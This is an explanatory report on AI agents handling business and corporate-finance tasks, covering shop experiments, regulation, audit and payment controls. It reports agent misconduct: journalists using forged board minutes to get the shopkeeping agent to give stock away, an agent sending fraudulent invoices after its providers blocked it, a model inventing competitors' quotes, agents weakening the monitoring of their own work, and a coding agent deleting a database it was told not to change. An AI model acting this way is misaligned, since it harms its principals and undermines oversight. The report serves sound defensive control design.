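Anthropic described the second phase in another report, *Project Vend* (December 2025). The company had switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had given it a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before placing an order. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

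Anthropic considers written procedures one of the most effective changes it made. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. This fits the results from EnterpriseArena, where a written monthly routine greatly improved survival. In the shop, however, the model, tools and instructions all changed over the same period, and employees had also begun to tire of haggling, so nobody can tell from the profits how much each change contributed.

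Anthropic added a second agent, as chief executive, to approve Claudius's financial decisions, but this did little good. Although discounts fell by about 80 per cent, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It used the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots. A second agent based on the same model may look like segregation of duties without providing an independent check.

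The improved shop still depended on people. Claudius could set prices alone but could not pay suppliers, so every purchase required a person. People also caught mistakes that both agents missed. When an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be delivered in January, the agents drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

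Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because training models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. Later models have sometimes erred in the other direction. In simulated vending contests in 2026, Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes and paid almost no refunds.

### Journalists against the shopkeeper

Anthropic also let outsiders attack the agent. In late 2025, Claudius ran a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks, which the newspaper described in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own.

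The article, which To Vima republished, describes how nearly 70 journalists wore down the first version of Claudius. One journalist accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and gave both away. The business was soon more than $1,000 in the red, although the paper later returned the PlayStation.

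The $80 limit could not have prevented most of this, because it applied to what the agent spent and much of the loss came from stock it gave away. In a finance department, a limit on payments leaves a similar gap if the agent can also issue credit notes, write off debts or change prices. The PlayStation cost several times the limit, so either a person let the purchase through or the limit didn't work as described.

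The second version used Sonnet 4.5, and the chief executive agent supervised it. It resisted until a reporter produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that never took place. The minutes suspended the chief executive's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent lost track of its goals as messages filled its context window. Anthropic added that this model had fewer safeguards than the models its customers use. But checking the minutes against a list of real directors would have exposed the forgery, however full the context window was.

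A later agent from Andon Labs did better against a simpler trick. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. One sent a fake letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues and told Vendo to treat a request as official, but Vendo refused. A single forged letter is a much weaker test than three weeks of persistent pressure, so this doesn't show that the problem is solved.

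### Newer agents with their own bank accounts

Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, told Fortune in June 2026 that the office vending business now ran so well he doubted humans could do much better, but he gave no figures. He said that agents do best in simple operations and that Andon Labs' shop and café, which involve employees and city regulations, are harder.

The results support his second point. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which uses Claude, $100,000 to run a shop in San Francisco. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a report by the news site SFGate that the balance had fallen to $60,000 about five months later. At that rate of loss, about $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last another seven and a half months, but the shop has a three-year lease.

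It is also unclear how much decision-making is delegated to Luna. Petersson said that the company's businesses had no human decision-makers, but the SFGate reporter found that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. A shop assistant told another publication that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

An AI runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which makes fewer than ten sales on most days. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many of those days, the AI model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in.

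The newest test used some of the strongest models of late 2026. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses of their own design. According to Faisal, each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and the agents ran the businesses for 77 hours without human help. All 15 lost money.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
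|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first by spending little. None of the businesses ran out of money, so the survival rate was 100 per cent by the measure used in the simulations. In EnterpriseArena, an agent that did almost nothing went bankrupt in its fifth year, but over 77 hours the same passivity was enough to come first. Three days is also too short for most new businesses to find customers, so the losses are little evidence of whether any of the 15 could have become profitable.

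### Wrong payments and false records

There are few publicly documented cases of an agent making a wrong payment or entry in a company's real accounts. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harm involving AI, includes an agent that lost money running a vending machine at The Wall Street Journal, but losing money was part of the experiment.

The clearest case of false financial documents also comes from a test. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and orders to make as much money as possible. One agent, using Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe to send strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, and none of the agents earned any revenue.

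If another company's accounts department had received any of those invoices, it would have seen a real document from a well-known payment service. Only a check for a matching order would have shown that nobody had asked for the work.

Vendo's mistake at the Fortune conference was less dramatic but closer to an everyday bookkeeping error. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. If a payment agent recorded a supplier's bill as paid when it wasn't, the company's books would show the debt as settled until the supplier complained.

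More serious incidents have occurred outside finance. *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026) discusses what recent cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic mean for finance chiefs. The experts Alexis consulted warned that agents can exceed their intended limits while pursuing a task. The risk grows when instructions are vague or the agent has no safe way to stop at an obstacle. Month-end work often has both features, since "get the books closed by Friday" doesn't specify what an agent should do with a difference it can't explain.

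OpenAI also disclosed in October 2026 that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work. If a manager told a finance agent to clear a backlog of payments, the agent might similarly switch off an alert for duplicate invoices that kept interrupting it. This would speed up the work but remove the record that someone would later need to find the duplicates.

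Attackers can also hijack an agent, as they did with an AI tool in the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Even an honest and competent agent can then cause a loss, because the attackers gain whatever access it has. The harm depends on the agent's permissions, and a test of its skill or honesty would not reveal it.

### What accountants report in surveys

Surveys show that AI use in accounting was initially low. Choi and Xie cite a Gartner estimate that 5 per cent had adopted generative AI in 2023. In their own survey of 277 accountants, about 10 per cent used AI in their daily routines and another 10 per cent had never tried it. The rest fell in between, so a survey could find that AI use is rare or nearly universal, depending on how it defines use.

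Murray reports that 62 per cent of the accountants worried about errors, 43 per cent about data security and 37 per cent about their jobs. But nearly half said that AI helped them meet deadlines more reliably and improve accuracy. The results appeared in mid-2025, before most of the agents in current tests existed.

More recent British figures are more negative. Accountancy Age's *AI ‘slop’ in the books* (2026) reported that 92 per cent of accountants wanted public AI tools that give financial advice to be regulated or restricted, and 33 per cent expected reliance on them to cause business failures. In March, Accountancy Age's *AI isn’t replacing accountants… it’s creating more work* (2026) reported that two-fifths of accountants spent four to ten hours a week fixing these tools' mistakes.

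These figures concern public chatbots such as ChatGPT, including those that accountants' clients consult for advice. They don't measure how well an agent works with a company's own records and controls. The March article also quotes an executive at Dext on why specialist tools differ from general chatbots, but Dext sells specialist accounting software and benefits if accountants distrust general chatbots.

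None of these surveys shows how many finance teams let an agent send a payment, post an entry or draw on a loan without approval, so they give a company little evidence of how much delegation is normal among its competitors. High adoption figures don't show this either, because they include both firms that use AI to draft emails and firms that let it pay suppliers.

### Why the published record is skewed

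Most of the favorable reports come from companies with something to sell, such as OpenAI and PwC, which sell the agents and advice that their announcements describe. A customer who reads the claim about five times as many contracts can't check how many of them contained mistakes. Academic research can have a milder version of this problem. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) points out that nine of the accountants in Choi and Xie's survey worked for the partner firm, and almost all the others used its software. The survey would therefore largely miss accountants who had tried the software and stopped using it.

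Self-reports add a further error, because an accountant can count the hours spent correcting a chatbot more easily than the hours saved by a correct suggestion. Choi and Xie's transaction records are more reliable in this respect, since they show when each firm closed its books.

Unreported failures may bias the evidence most. Suppose 200 companies try a finance agent and half of them succeed. If 30 per cent of the successful companies publish their results but only 3 per cent of the others do, readers will see 30 successes and three failures. The success rate will appear to be 91 per cent, although it is actually 50 per cent. Companies also can't report errors they haven't found, such as a false expense that made the books match the bank's records.

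The shop experiments probably overstate how often agents would fail in corporate finance. Anthropic invited journalists to break its vending machine, and Bottleneck Labs gave its agents an open-ended order to make money, which few finance departments would do. Reporters also have more reason to cover an odd failure, such as an agent buying a live fish, than months of correct restocking.

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of everything the agent did, including the work that went well. For a payment agent, the useful figures would be how many invoices it handled, how many it got wrong, and how many of those errors someone caught before payment. If the agent prepared 40,000 invoices and got 60 wrong, and reviewers caught 55 of those, the company made five bad payments, or one in 8,000. The same count for the company's human clerks would show whether the agent was an improvement.

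## How companies, auditors and regulators assess an agent

A company can start counting an agent's mistakes before giving it any real authority. It can test the agent on past work, then run it alongside staff, and then let it handle a small share of live work. Published guidance covers these stages in some form, but most of it is voluntary, and its examples tend to be illustrative rather than drawn from the records of named companies.

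### Deciding how much could go wrong

The possible loss determines how much evidence a company needs. *Super Intelligence* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), introduced one way to classify uses of AI. The OCC supervises national banks in the United States and wrote the framework for its own examiners. Following a recent executive order, it now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

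The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a use by its possible consequences, how much authority the agent has to act, and how closely people oversee it, more than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists further factors, including whether anyone can reverse the decision and which systems the agent can reach.

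A finance team can turn this into a rough figure:

possible loss = value handled per day × days before someone would notice × share the company could not recover

Suppose an agent pays 400 invoices a day, averaging $5,000 each, and the company could recover 70 per cent of any wrong payments. If someone checks the bank account once every five working days, a fault that affected every payment could cost $3 million ($2 million a day × 5 days × 30 per cent not recovered). With a daily check, it could cost $600,000. The same agent therefore belongs in a lower risk class at a company that checks its account more often.

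The company should also write down what the agent is for. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests recording what an agent should and should not do, who may start it, which data it may use, which actions it may take, and when a person must review or suspend it. COSO recommends an inventory of every use, with a named owner for each, and regular searches for tools that staff have adopted without approval. It also advises companies to ask whether ordinary software would be more reliable. This question matters because fixed rules beat many agents in simulated businesses.

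### Tests on past work

The easiest evidence to get comes from work the company has already finished and corrected. The company gives the agent the records for a past month, and a reviewer compares the agent's entries with the final books.

The test cases must include difficult documents as well as common ones. In one of COSO's examples, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The AI was accurate on clean PDFs but much less so on scanned faxes. If 95 per cent of the contracts were clean PDFs and the rest were faxes, a tool that got 99 per cent of the PDFs and 60 per cent of the faxes right would still score 97 per cent overall. The team would see the weakness only if it scored the two kinds of document separately.

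The agent must have access only to the information the accountants had at the time. If it can open April's corrections while closing the March books, its score will be too high. A model may also have learned from its training data what later happened to interest rates or a well-known customer.

Past records are a good test of an agent's bookkeeping, because the right entry usually exists, but a poor test of its funding decisions. The files may show that a bank refused the treasurer's request in May, but not whether it would have agreed if an agent had asked in February. The company can at least test the forecasts behind the decision, by giving the agent the data available in February and comparing its prediction with the actual cash balance in May.

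### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent works on live data while people still make the decisions. COSO describes a small version of this for a tool that extracts contract clauses. Before the tool handles a new type of clause in real work, it goes through a side-by-side pilot, and the tool's owner reviews the results.

The main evidence is a record of the cases where the agent and the company's clerks disagree. Suppose both assign the same 5,000 invoices to accounts and disagree on 100. A senior accountant reviews those 100 and finds that the agent was wrong on 60 and the clerks on 40. The error rate appears to be 1.2 per cent for the agent and 0.8 per cent for the clerks. But both may have made the same mistake on some of the other 4,900, so the accountant should also check a sample of those.

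Shadow mode has a serious weakness as a test of work that builds on earlier work. If the agent starts each month from books that people have closed, its own errors don't carry over into the next month. In AccountingBench, the agent started each month from its own earlier books. A company can do the same by letting the agent keep a separate copy of the books for six months or a year without corrections.

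There is no such remedy for funding. If a treasurer raises $20 million while the agent is in shadow mode, the agent sees that money in the account the next month, even if it would have let the cash run down.

### The pilot and the approval

In *Get governance right before scaling AI* (Davison, 2026), Alex Levine of the research firm Gartner advises finance chiefs to use their first agent to test their controls, and not to judge it mainly by the money it saves. Levine recommends a contained task whose errors people can see and reverse, away from regulatory reporting and anything that might force the company to restate its accounts. The company should settle the agent's data access, permitted actions and required reviews before development begins. The agent should first work in a sandbox, a separate environment where its actions do not affect the business.

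By Levine's standard, the pilot succeeds if the finance team can reconstruct, for every run, what the agent planned, which records it opened and what it produced. The team also keeps a log of failures and their fixes. These records are useful even if the agent performs badly, because the next agent will need the same logs and review steps.

However, a low-risk pilot reveals little about how an agent handles risky work. An agent that sorts expense claims without trouble for three months may still handle borrowing badly. A pilot that runs from January to March also misses the year-end close, and may miss a loan repayment that falls due every six months. Each new kind of task therefore needs its own pilot, with limits tight enough that a failure does little damage.

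After a successful pilot, someone has to accept responsibility for the agent. COSO suggests that a committee with members from legal, compliance, IT, risk and business teams approve the important uses. The committee should approve one exact combination of model version, instructions, tools and thresholds. A new written procedure alone greatly changed Gemini 3.5 Flash's results in EnterpriseArena, so a record that named only the model would not show what had been approved.

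COSO gives an example of what approval might cover in bookkeeping. An agent that reconciles accounts may post an entry by itself only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. All other entries go to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then sample the new postings. This control depends on an accurate confidence score, so the company has to check the score against real outcomes. If the agent is right on only 90 per cent of the matches to which it gives 99 per cent confidence, the threshold will let through ten times as many errors as intended.

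### Monitoring and retesting

Once the agent is in use, the company compares its output with actual results. In COSO's example, an AI model makes forecasts from past sales and economic data. If the forecasts differ from actual results by more than a set tolerance for two periods in a row, the company retrains the model or returns to the previous version.

Faults can start outside the agent. In another of COSO's examples, a freight carrier changed the format of its data, and fuel surcharges silently disappeared from a company's cost reports. The company then added a nightly check that every expected field had arrived. With a similar gap, a cash forecast would understate future bills.

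COSO warns that routine monitoring may miss a gradual loss of accuracy. It therefore recommends periodic separate evaluations using historical and hypothetical data, independent challengers or simulated attacks. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

An agent should be tested again before a change to its model takes effect. For an expense-monitoring model, COSO describes comparing the new version side by side with the old one and requiring both the owner and the reviewers to sign off on the comparison. Vendors can make this difficult by updating a model without warning, so COSO suggests that companies may need a contractual right to advance notice.

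The legal team with the faxes later had this problem when a vendor updated the software that reads scanned text and its accuracy fell. The team's quarterly monitoring caught the change, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. But with quarterly checks, a fault that starts at a random time goes undetected for an average of six weeks. The fix also required the old version to still be available, and a vendor that hosts a model may withdraw old versions.

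COSO wants companies to treat instructions, thresholds and data sources as controlled settings too, keeping a history of changes and a plan for undoing them. An agent that keeps notes is harder to control because it can change its own working rules every day. DeepSeek's mistaken rule about returned chairs in OutfitterBench, for example, arose without any vendor update. A company could have someone review new rules in the agent's notes each week, and rerun the tests on past work with the current notes loaded.

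### Which rules apply to whom

Few of the frameworks people cite for finance agents are binding, and the ones that address agents most directly are mostly written for banks. The table lists their status as of December 2026.

| Framework | Status | Who it is for | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Binding | Companies listed in the US | Managers need evidence for any reporting control that depends on it |
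| COSO guidance on generative AI | Voluntary, February 2026 | Any organisation | Named owners, validation, change control and monitoring |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, 2023 | Any organisation | A management system for AI, which an outside body can certify |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary, 2023 | Any organisation | A process for finding, measuring and managing its risks |
| IMDA framework for agents | Voluntary, 2026 | Any organisation | Limits set in advance and people who answer for its actions |
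| SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 | Not enforceable, April 2026 | US banks | Agents are outside its scope |
| OCC examiner framework | Not enforceable, November 2026 | OCC examiners | Questions that an examiner may ask |
| MAS guidelines on AI risk | Issued October 2026, effective 2027 and 2028 | Financial institutions in Singapore | Oversight, risk management and controls from design to retirement |
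| EU AI Act | Binding, in phases | Developers and users of AI in the EU | Strict duties for listed high-risk uses |

The most important rule for an ordinary listed company is in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers to assess every year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting works. At larger listed companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on whether it works. Most companies use COSO's 2013 framework for the assessment. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes that framework, which sets authoritative expectations, from supporting material such as the new AI guidance. A company can ignore the AI guidance without breaking a rule, but its managers must still show that their controls work.

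Sarbanes-Oxley covers the accuracy of a company's accounts and does little to regulate the quality of its decisions. If an agent lets a company's cash run down and the accountants record every dollar correctly, the company may fail without any fault in its controls over financial reporting. This part of the act does not apply to private companies.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the framework from NIST, the US standards institute, cover a wider range of risks but in less detail. The ISO standard requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the effects of its AI systems and audit itself. A certificate confirms that the organisation has these processes, but not that its payment agent is accurate. The NIST framework groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Neither document sets a minimum accuracy for cash forecasts.

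NIST may produce more specific guidance. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reports that a centre within NIST launched an initiative on AI agents in February. Two banking associations responded by asking NIST to keep any guidance voluntary and not tied to particular technologies.

The EU AI Act treats only some financial uses of AI as high-risk. Its list includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, and setting prices for life and health insurance. It also includes certain decisions about workers, which could cover an agent that decides bonuses. The list does not include forecasting cash, paying suppliers or arranging a company's own loans. If the consumer lender in EnterpriseArena operated in the EU, the act would treat an agent that decided which applicants could borrow as high-risk,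 but not one that raised the lender's own money. The act's separate duties for general-purpose models fall mainly on their developers.

### What changed for banks

For 15 years, American banks relied on guidance known as SR 11-7 for testing the models behind their decisions. It called for people independent of the developers to check whether a model's method suited its purpose, then compare its predictions with actual results.

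Three federal regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps those two forms of validation but defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and banks will not face supervisory criticism solely for not following it.

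Oddly, the guidance covers a statistical forecast of a bank's deposits but not an agent that moves money based on that forecast. Banks still have to manage the agent's risk. *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), by Roval AI, which sells AI governance software, points out that the sentence after the exclusion leaves a bank's own risk management to determine the controls for such tools. The regulators said they would ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

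The OCC's November framework partly fills the gap. It covers 16 topics, including testing, audit, vendors and recovery from failures. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it. A bank would still be unwise to ignore it, because it lists questions its examiner may ask. Companies outside banking can use the same list for free.

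In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that the umbrella group for US state regulators has also published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks. In *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

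Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), went further by issuing guidelines on 7 October 2026 that explicitly cover AI agents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they apply to all financial institutions. The parts on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle follow a year later. Breaking MAS guidelines can affect how MAS judges an institution, but it is not an offence in itself.

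Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) announced a toolkit that MAS developed with a group of 24 banks, insurers and other firms. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a July proposal for safeguards that operate while an agent carries out financial tasks. Such safeguards suit agents better than a yearly validation because an agent can go wrong between tests. The MAS guidelines do not cover a manufacturer's treasury team in Singapore, which has only IMDA's voluntary framework to follow.

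### What an auditor can rely on when answers vary

Auditors can test an ordinary program, such as one that blocks any payment without a matching order, once or a few times and then rely on it until someone changes it. This assumes that an unchanged program will keep handling the same input the same way. An LLM agent may not, since it can match an invoice correctly one day and wrongly the next with the same instructions.

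The variation matters less if the auditor tests the entries themselves. An auditor who traces a $40,000 expense to a signed contract, a delivery record and a bank payment has good evidence for it, whether a clerk, a rule or an agent made the entry. The variation becomes a problem when the company wants the auditor to accept the agent's work as a control.

COSO uses two examples to distinguish relying on AI from relying on a person. In the first, AI matches journal entries to their supporting documents, and a manager approves the postings after looking only at the AI's output. The company is relying on the AI, so it needs to keep the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, show how it resolved exceptions, and retain enough evidence that the control worked. In the second, the AI suggests matches, but a member of staff repeats the matching for all the items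 or a sample and records the result. The company is then relying on the person, so it can keep less evidence about the AI.

An auditor testing the first arrangement would have to treat the agent somewhat like a human employee and examine many of its decisions. If 59 randomly chosen matches were all correct, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 5 per cent. This result would apply only to the version that made those matches, so if the model were updated in July, the auditor would need a second sample for the rest of the year.

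Rerunning an agent does not replace a record of its original run. COSO recommends keeping logs of instructions, outputs, model versions and settings for important processes. Even a complete log needs careful reading, because an agent's account of its reasons can be wrong. Given the wrong citations in FinBalance, an auditor would also want to open the cited documents.

Fixed software can avoid much of this difficulty. If an agent proposes each match and a conventional program then confirms that the supplier, amount and order number agree, the auditor can test the program in the usual way. The agent's proposals may vary, but the program will reject a wrong one if the amounts differ. COSO's validation methods include comparing results with those of a fixed algorithm and comparing independent AI models with each other. Comparing models is the weaker check when they share blind spots, as Anthropic's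 shopkeeping agent and its AI chief executive did.

COSO also suggests that companies may have to redefine a "control failure" by setting acceptable ranges for accuracy, bias, security and other qualities. That is sensible for managing an agent, but the accounts must still meet the same standard. An agent that gets 0.5 per cent of 100,000 entries wrong makes 500 mistakes. If each is $40, they total $20,000, which a large company's auditor would probably ignore. If one of them is $20 million, the financial statements could be misleading.

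### Vendor reports and insurance

Many companies will buy their agents from vendors, and COSO notes that customers have limited visibility into a vendor's training data, updates and internal controls. Vendors usually address this by providing reports from independent accountants. A SOC 2 report covers matters such as security and confidentiality. A SOC 1 report covers the vendor's controls that affect its customers' financial reporting, and for the "Type 2" version the accountant tests whether those controls worked over a period of months.

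SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports do not assess whether the agent makes good decisions with a customer's records. A SOC 2 report might confirm that only authorised engineers can change the software, but the agent could still record an annual licence as a single month's expense. A SOC 1 report normally lists controls that the customer must operate itself, and the vendor's assurance is incomplete without them. If the vendor builds on another developer's model, the report may leave out that developer's controls. A buyer should therefore check what the report covers and whether the model version now in use was already running on the dates it covers.

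Insurance against an agent's mistakes is also uncertain. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that standard policies leave significant gaps. According to the same report, US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. The rise is so large partly because few companies used the technology in 2021, and lawsuits by other people are a different risk from a company's own losses.

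Crime insurance typically covers theft by employees and certain frauds by outsiders. Depending on the policy's wording, the second category might include theft by someone who hijacks an agent. It is not a crime when an agent misreads an invoice and pays ten times the right amount, and asking for a loan too late is just a bad business decision. A treasurer could put these cases to the insurer in writing before the agent starts work. Even if the policy covered the overpayment, the insurer might pay too late to help a company that needed the cash that week.

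### Which checks would catch a slow failure

GPT-5.4's simulated lender would have passed many of these tests. The agent read the cash flow statement correctly in its first month, so it might have done well on past cases, and a one-year pilot would have ended long before the first crisis.

In month 27, GPT-5.4 relied on an old cash balance that was about 9 per cent too high. A simple monitor that compared every balance the agent used with the bank's record, and allowed a difference of up to 5 per cent, would have flagged the error 32 months before the company failed.

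COSO's forecasting check would have been useful for the larger Qwen model, which kept assuming growth of 3 per cent a month while its loan portfolio shrank. If the portfolio figures that Han and colleagues give are for successive month-ends, each forecast was about 6 per cent too high, and a 5 per cent tolerance would have triggered a review after two months. The check would have been of little use for GPT-5.4, which ran a forecast in its first month and then mostly stopped running them. A company therefore has to require a new forecast every month and treat a missing one as a fault.

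False entries that make the books balance are harder to find. Suppose an agent invents one such entry a month among 1,000 genuine ones. A random sample of 60 entries from the whole year would have about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the 12 false entries. The auditor would be much more likely to find them by examining every entry the agent made after a failed reconciliation, but this is possible only if the logs record the failure as well as the final, balanced result.

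The annual audit might also give some warning. US auditors must consider whether there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for a year after the date of its accounts. If the lender run by GPT-5.4 had ended its financial year in month 48, the following year would have included its failure in month 59. But the auditor would have seen a company with no debt that had just survived one cash squeeze, and might not have foreseen the next.

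A company can use a stress test to see how its agent handles such conditions without waiting for them to occur. It could start the agent in the middle of a simulated downturn, with two years of notes from a calm period in its memory and customers beginning to pay late. After six simulated months, the finance team would know whether the agent had checked the bank balance and requested money early enough for it to arrive in time.

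## Limits and approvals around an agent that can move money

Tests and monitoring show how often an agent makes errors, and payment controls limit how much each error can cost. An agent that can pay out only $10,000 a day can lose at most $70,000 in a week, whether it misreads invoices or a thief takes control of it. Most of these controls are older than language models and need some changes for agents, which work faster than clerks, read text from strangers all day and may try again after a refusal.

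### Why an instruction is weaker than a limit

A company can write "never pay more than $10,000 without approval" in an agent's instructions, but nothing forces the model's output to comply. An email that calls a payment urgent, for example, may lead the model to propose paying $12,000. If the limit is built into the payment system, the software checks the amount and blocks the unapproved payment, regardless of why the model proposed it.

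Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls limits that exist only as written instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one example, a coding agent deleted a live database after being clearly told not to change anything. Ordinary access controls could have blocked the deletion. Baracaldo accepts written rules to guide an agent's plans, but not to guarantee compliance.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents handled simulated customer refunds with and without software enforcement of the company's policy. The policy allowed a refund only after the customer had turned down an extension and then a credit. Agents built on six models could all look up this policy. Without enforcement, they paid refunds too early in 5, 9 or 18 of 30 trials, depending on how the researchers arranged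 the agents' tools. When software enforced the order of the steps, no early refund went through in 60 trials.

The software blocked a refund in 20 of those 60 trials, and in six of those 20 the agent never completed a valid one afterward. A named person should therefore follow up on each blocked payment, because otherwise a supplier may wait for money that nobody is trying to send.

In another test, a customer asked for a $1,200 refund when the software's limit was $500. No refund above $500 went through in 60 trials, but in nine the agent paid $500 without the customer's agreement instead of passing the request on. Stettler and colleagues sell the product they tested, and they used a simulated version of its controls. But a generic gateway with the same rule about the order of steps also stopped every early refund.

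### Separate duties, logins and permissions

PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) argues that a finance agent's authority is a bigger risk than its tendency to make things up. A dishonest clerk who invents a supplier normally needs a colleague to approve the invoice. If one agent can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments, a single mistake or planted instruction is enough to cause an improper payment.

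The same problem arises when no money leaves the bank. In *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function*, the consultancy Uniqus gives the example of a system that can propose, justify and post a credit reducing what a customer owes.

The work can be divided so that the agent matches invoices with orders, an employee approves new suppliers, and fixed software releases the payments. The delivery record should come from the warehouse. A second agent is a poor substitute for the employee, because the same forged board minutes fooled both agents at The Wall Street Journal. Baracaldo also advises against using a model to guard itself.

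Each agent also needs its own login. If it uses the treasurer's, the bank's records can't show which of them made a payment, and the company can't revoke the agent's access without revoking the treasurer's. The login should carry only the permissions the job requires, so an agent that forecasts cash should be able to read bank balances but not move money.

Stettler and colleagues tested agents with a user who claimed that a manager had verbally approved deleting some accounts. Agents with every tool available deleted the accounts in 23 of 60 trials. When a coordinating agent could hand the request to specialist agents, a deletion went through in 3 of 60. When the agents could not access the administrator's tools, no deletions went through. Restricting access adds almost no delay to a payment, but someone has to update the permissions whenever the agent's job changes.

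### Spending limits

An agent can accidentally bypass a limit on single payments. If the limit is $10,000, the agent could pay a $48,000 invoice in five payments of $9,600. A company therefore also needs limits on daily and monthly totals.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, checks each payment's size, timing and recipient, and whether the agent has paid that recipient before. It also checks the running totals for the day, week and month. These totals include money set aside for payments still in progress, so two payments can't both use the last $5,000 of a budget. If no rule permits a payment, the protocol refers it to a person for review.

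Combining rules can create gaps. In *AESP*, a payment goes through if any one rule allows it, so the loosest matching rule sets the limit. Suppose a company has a $10,000 limit for ordinary invoices and a $100,000 limit for emergency repairs. If the second rule doesn't define an emergency, the agent can pay a $60,000 stationery bill under that rule.

Separate budgets for each supplier have a similar weakness, because the total the agent can spend grows with each supplier added. With ten suppliers and $20,000 for each, the agent can spend $200,000, and an eleventh raises this to $220,000 even though nobody has changed a limit. The payment software company Dakota requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a recipient to an agent's list.

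A limit also has to be switched on. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company's rules for spending on AI models, which can warn users at 90 per cent of their allowance and block them at 100 per cent. The rules' designers made new ones active by default, because a cap that someone forgot to enable has no effect and nothing alerts anyone to the mistake.

Even a well-designed limit doesn't check what a payment is for. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still buy something it wasn't authorised to buy. If a manager approves $900 for a software licence, for instance, a $900 limit would also let the agent buy a chair. Checking each payment against an approved order prevents most of these purchases.

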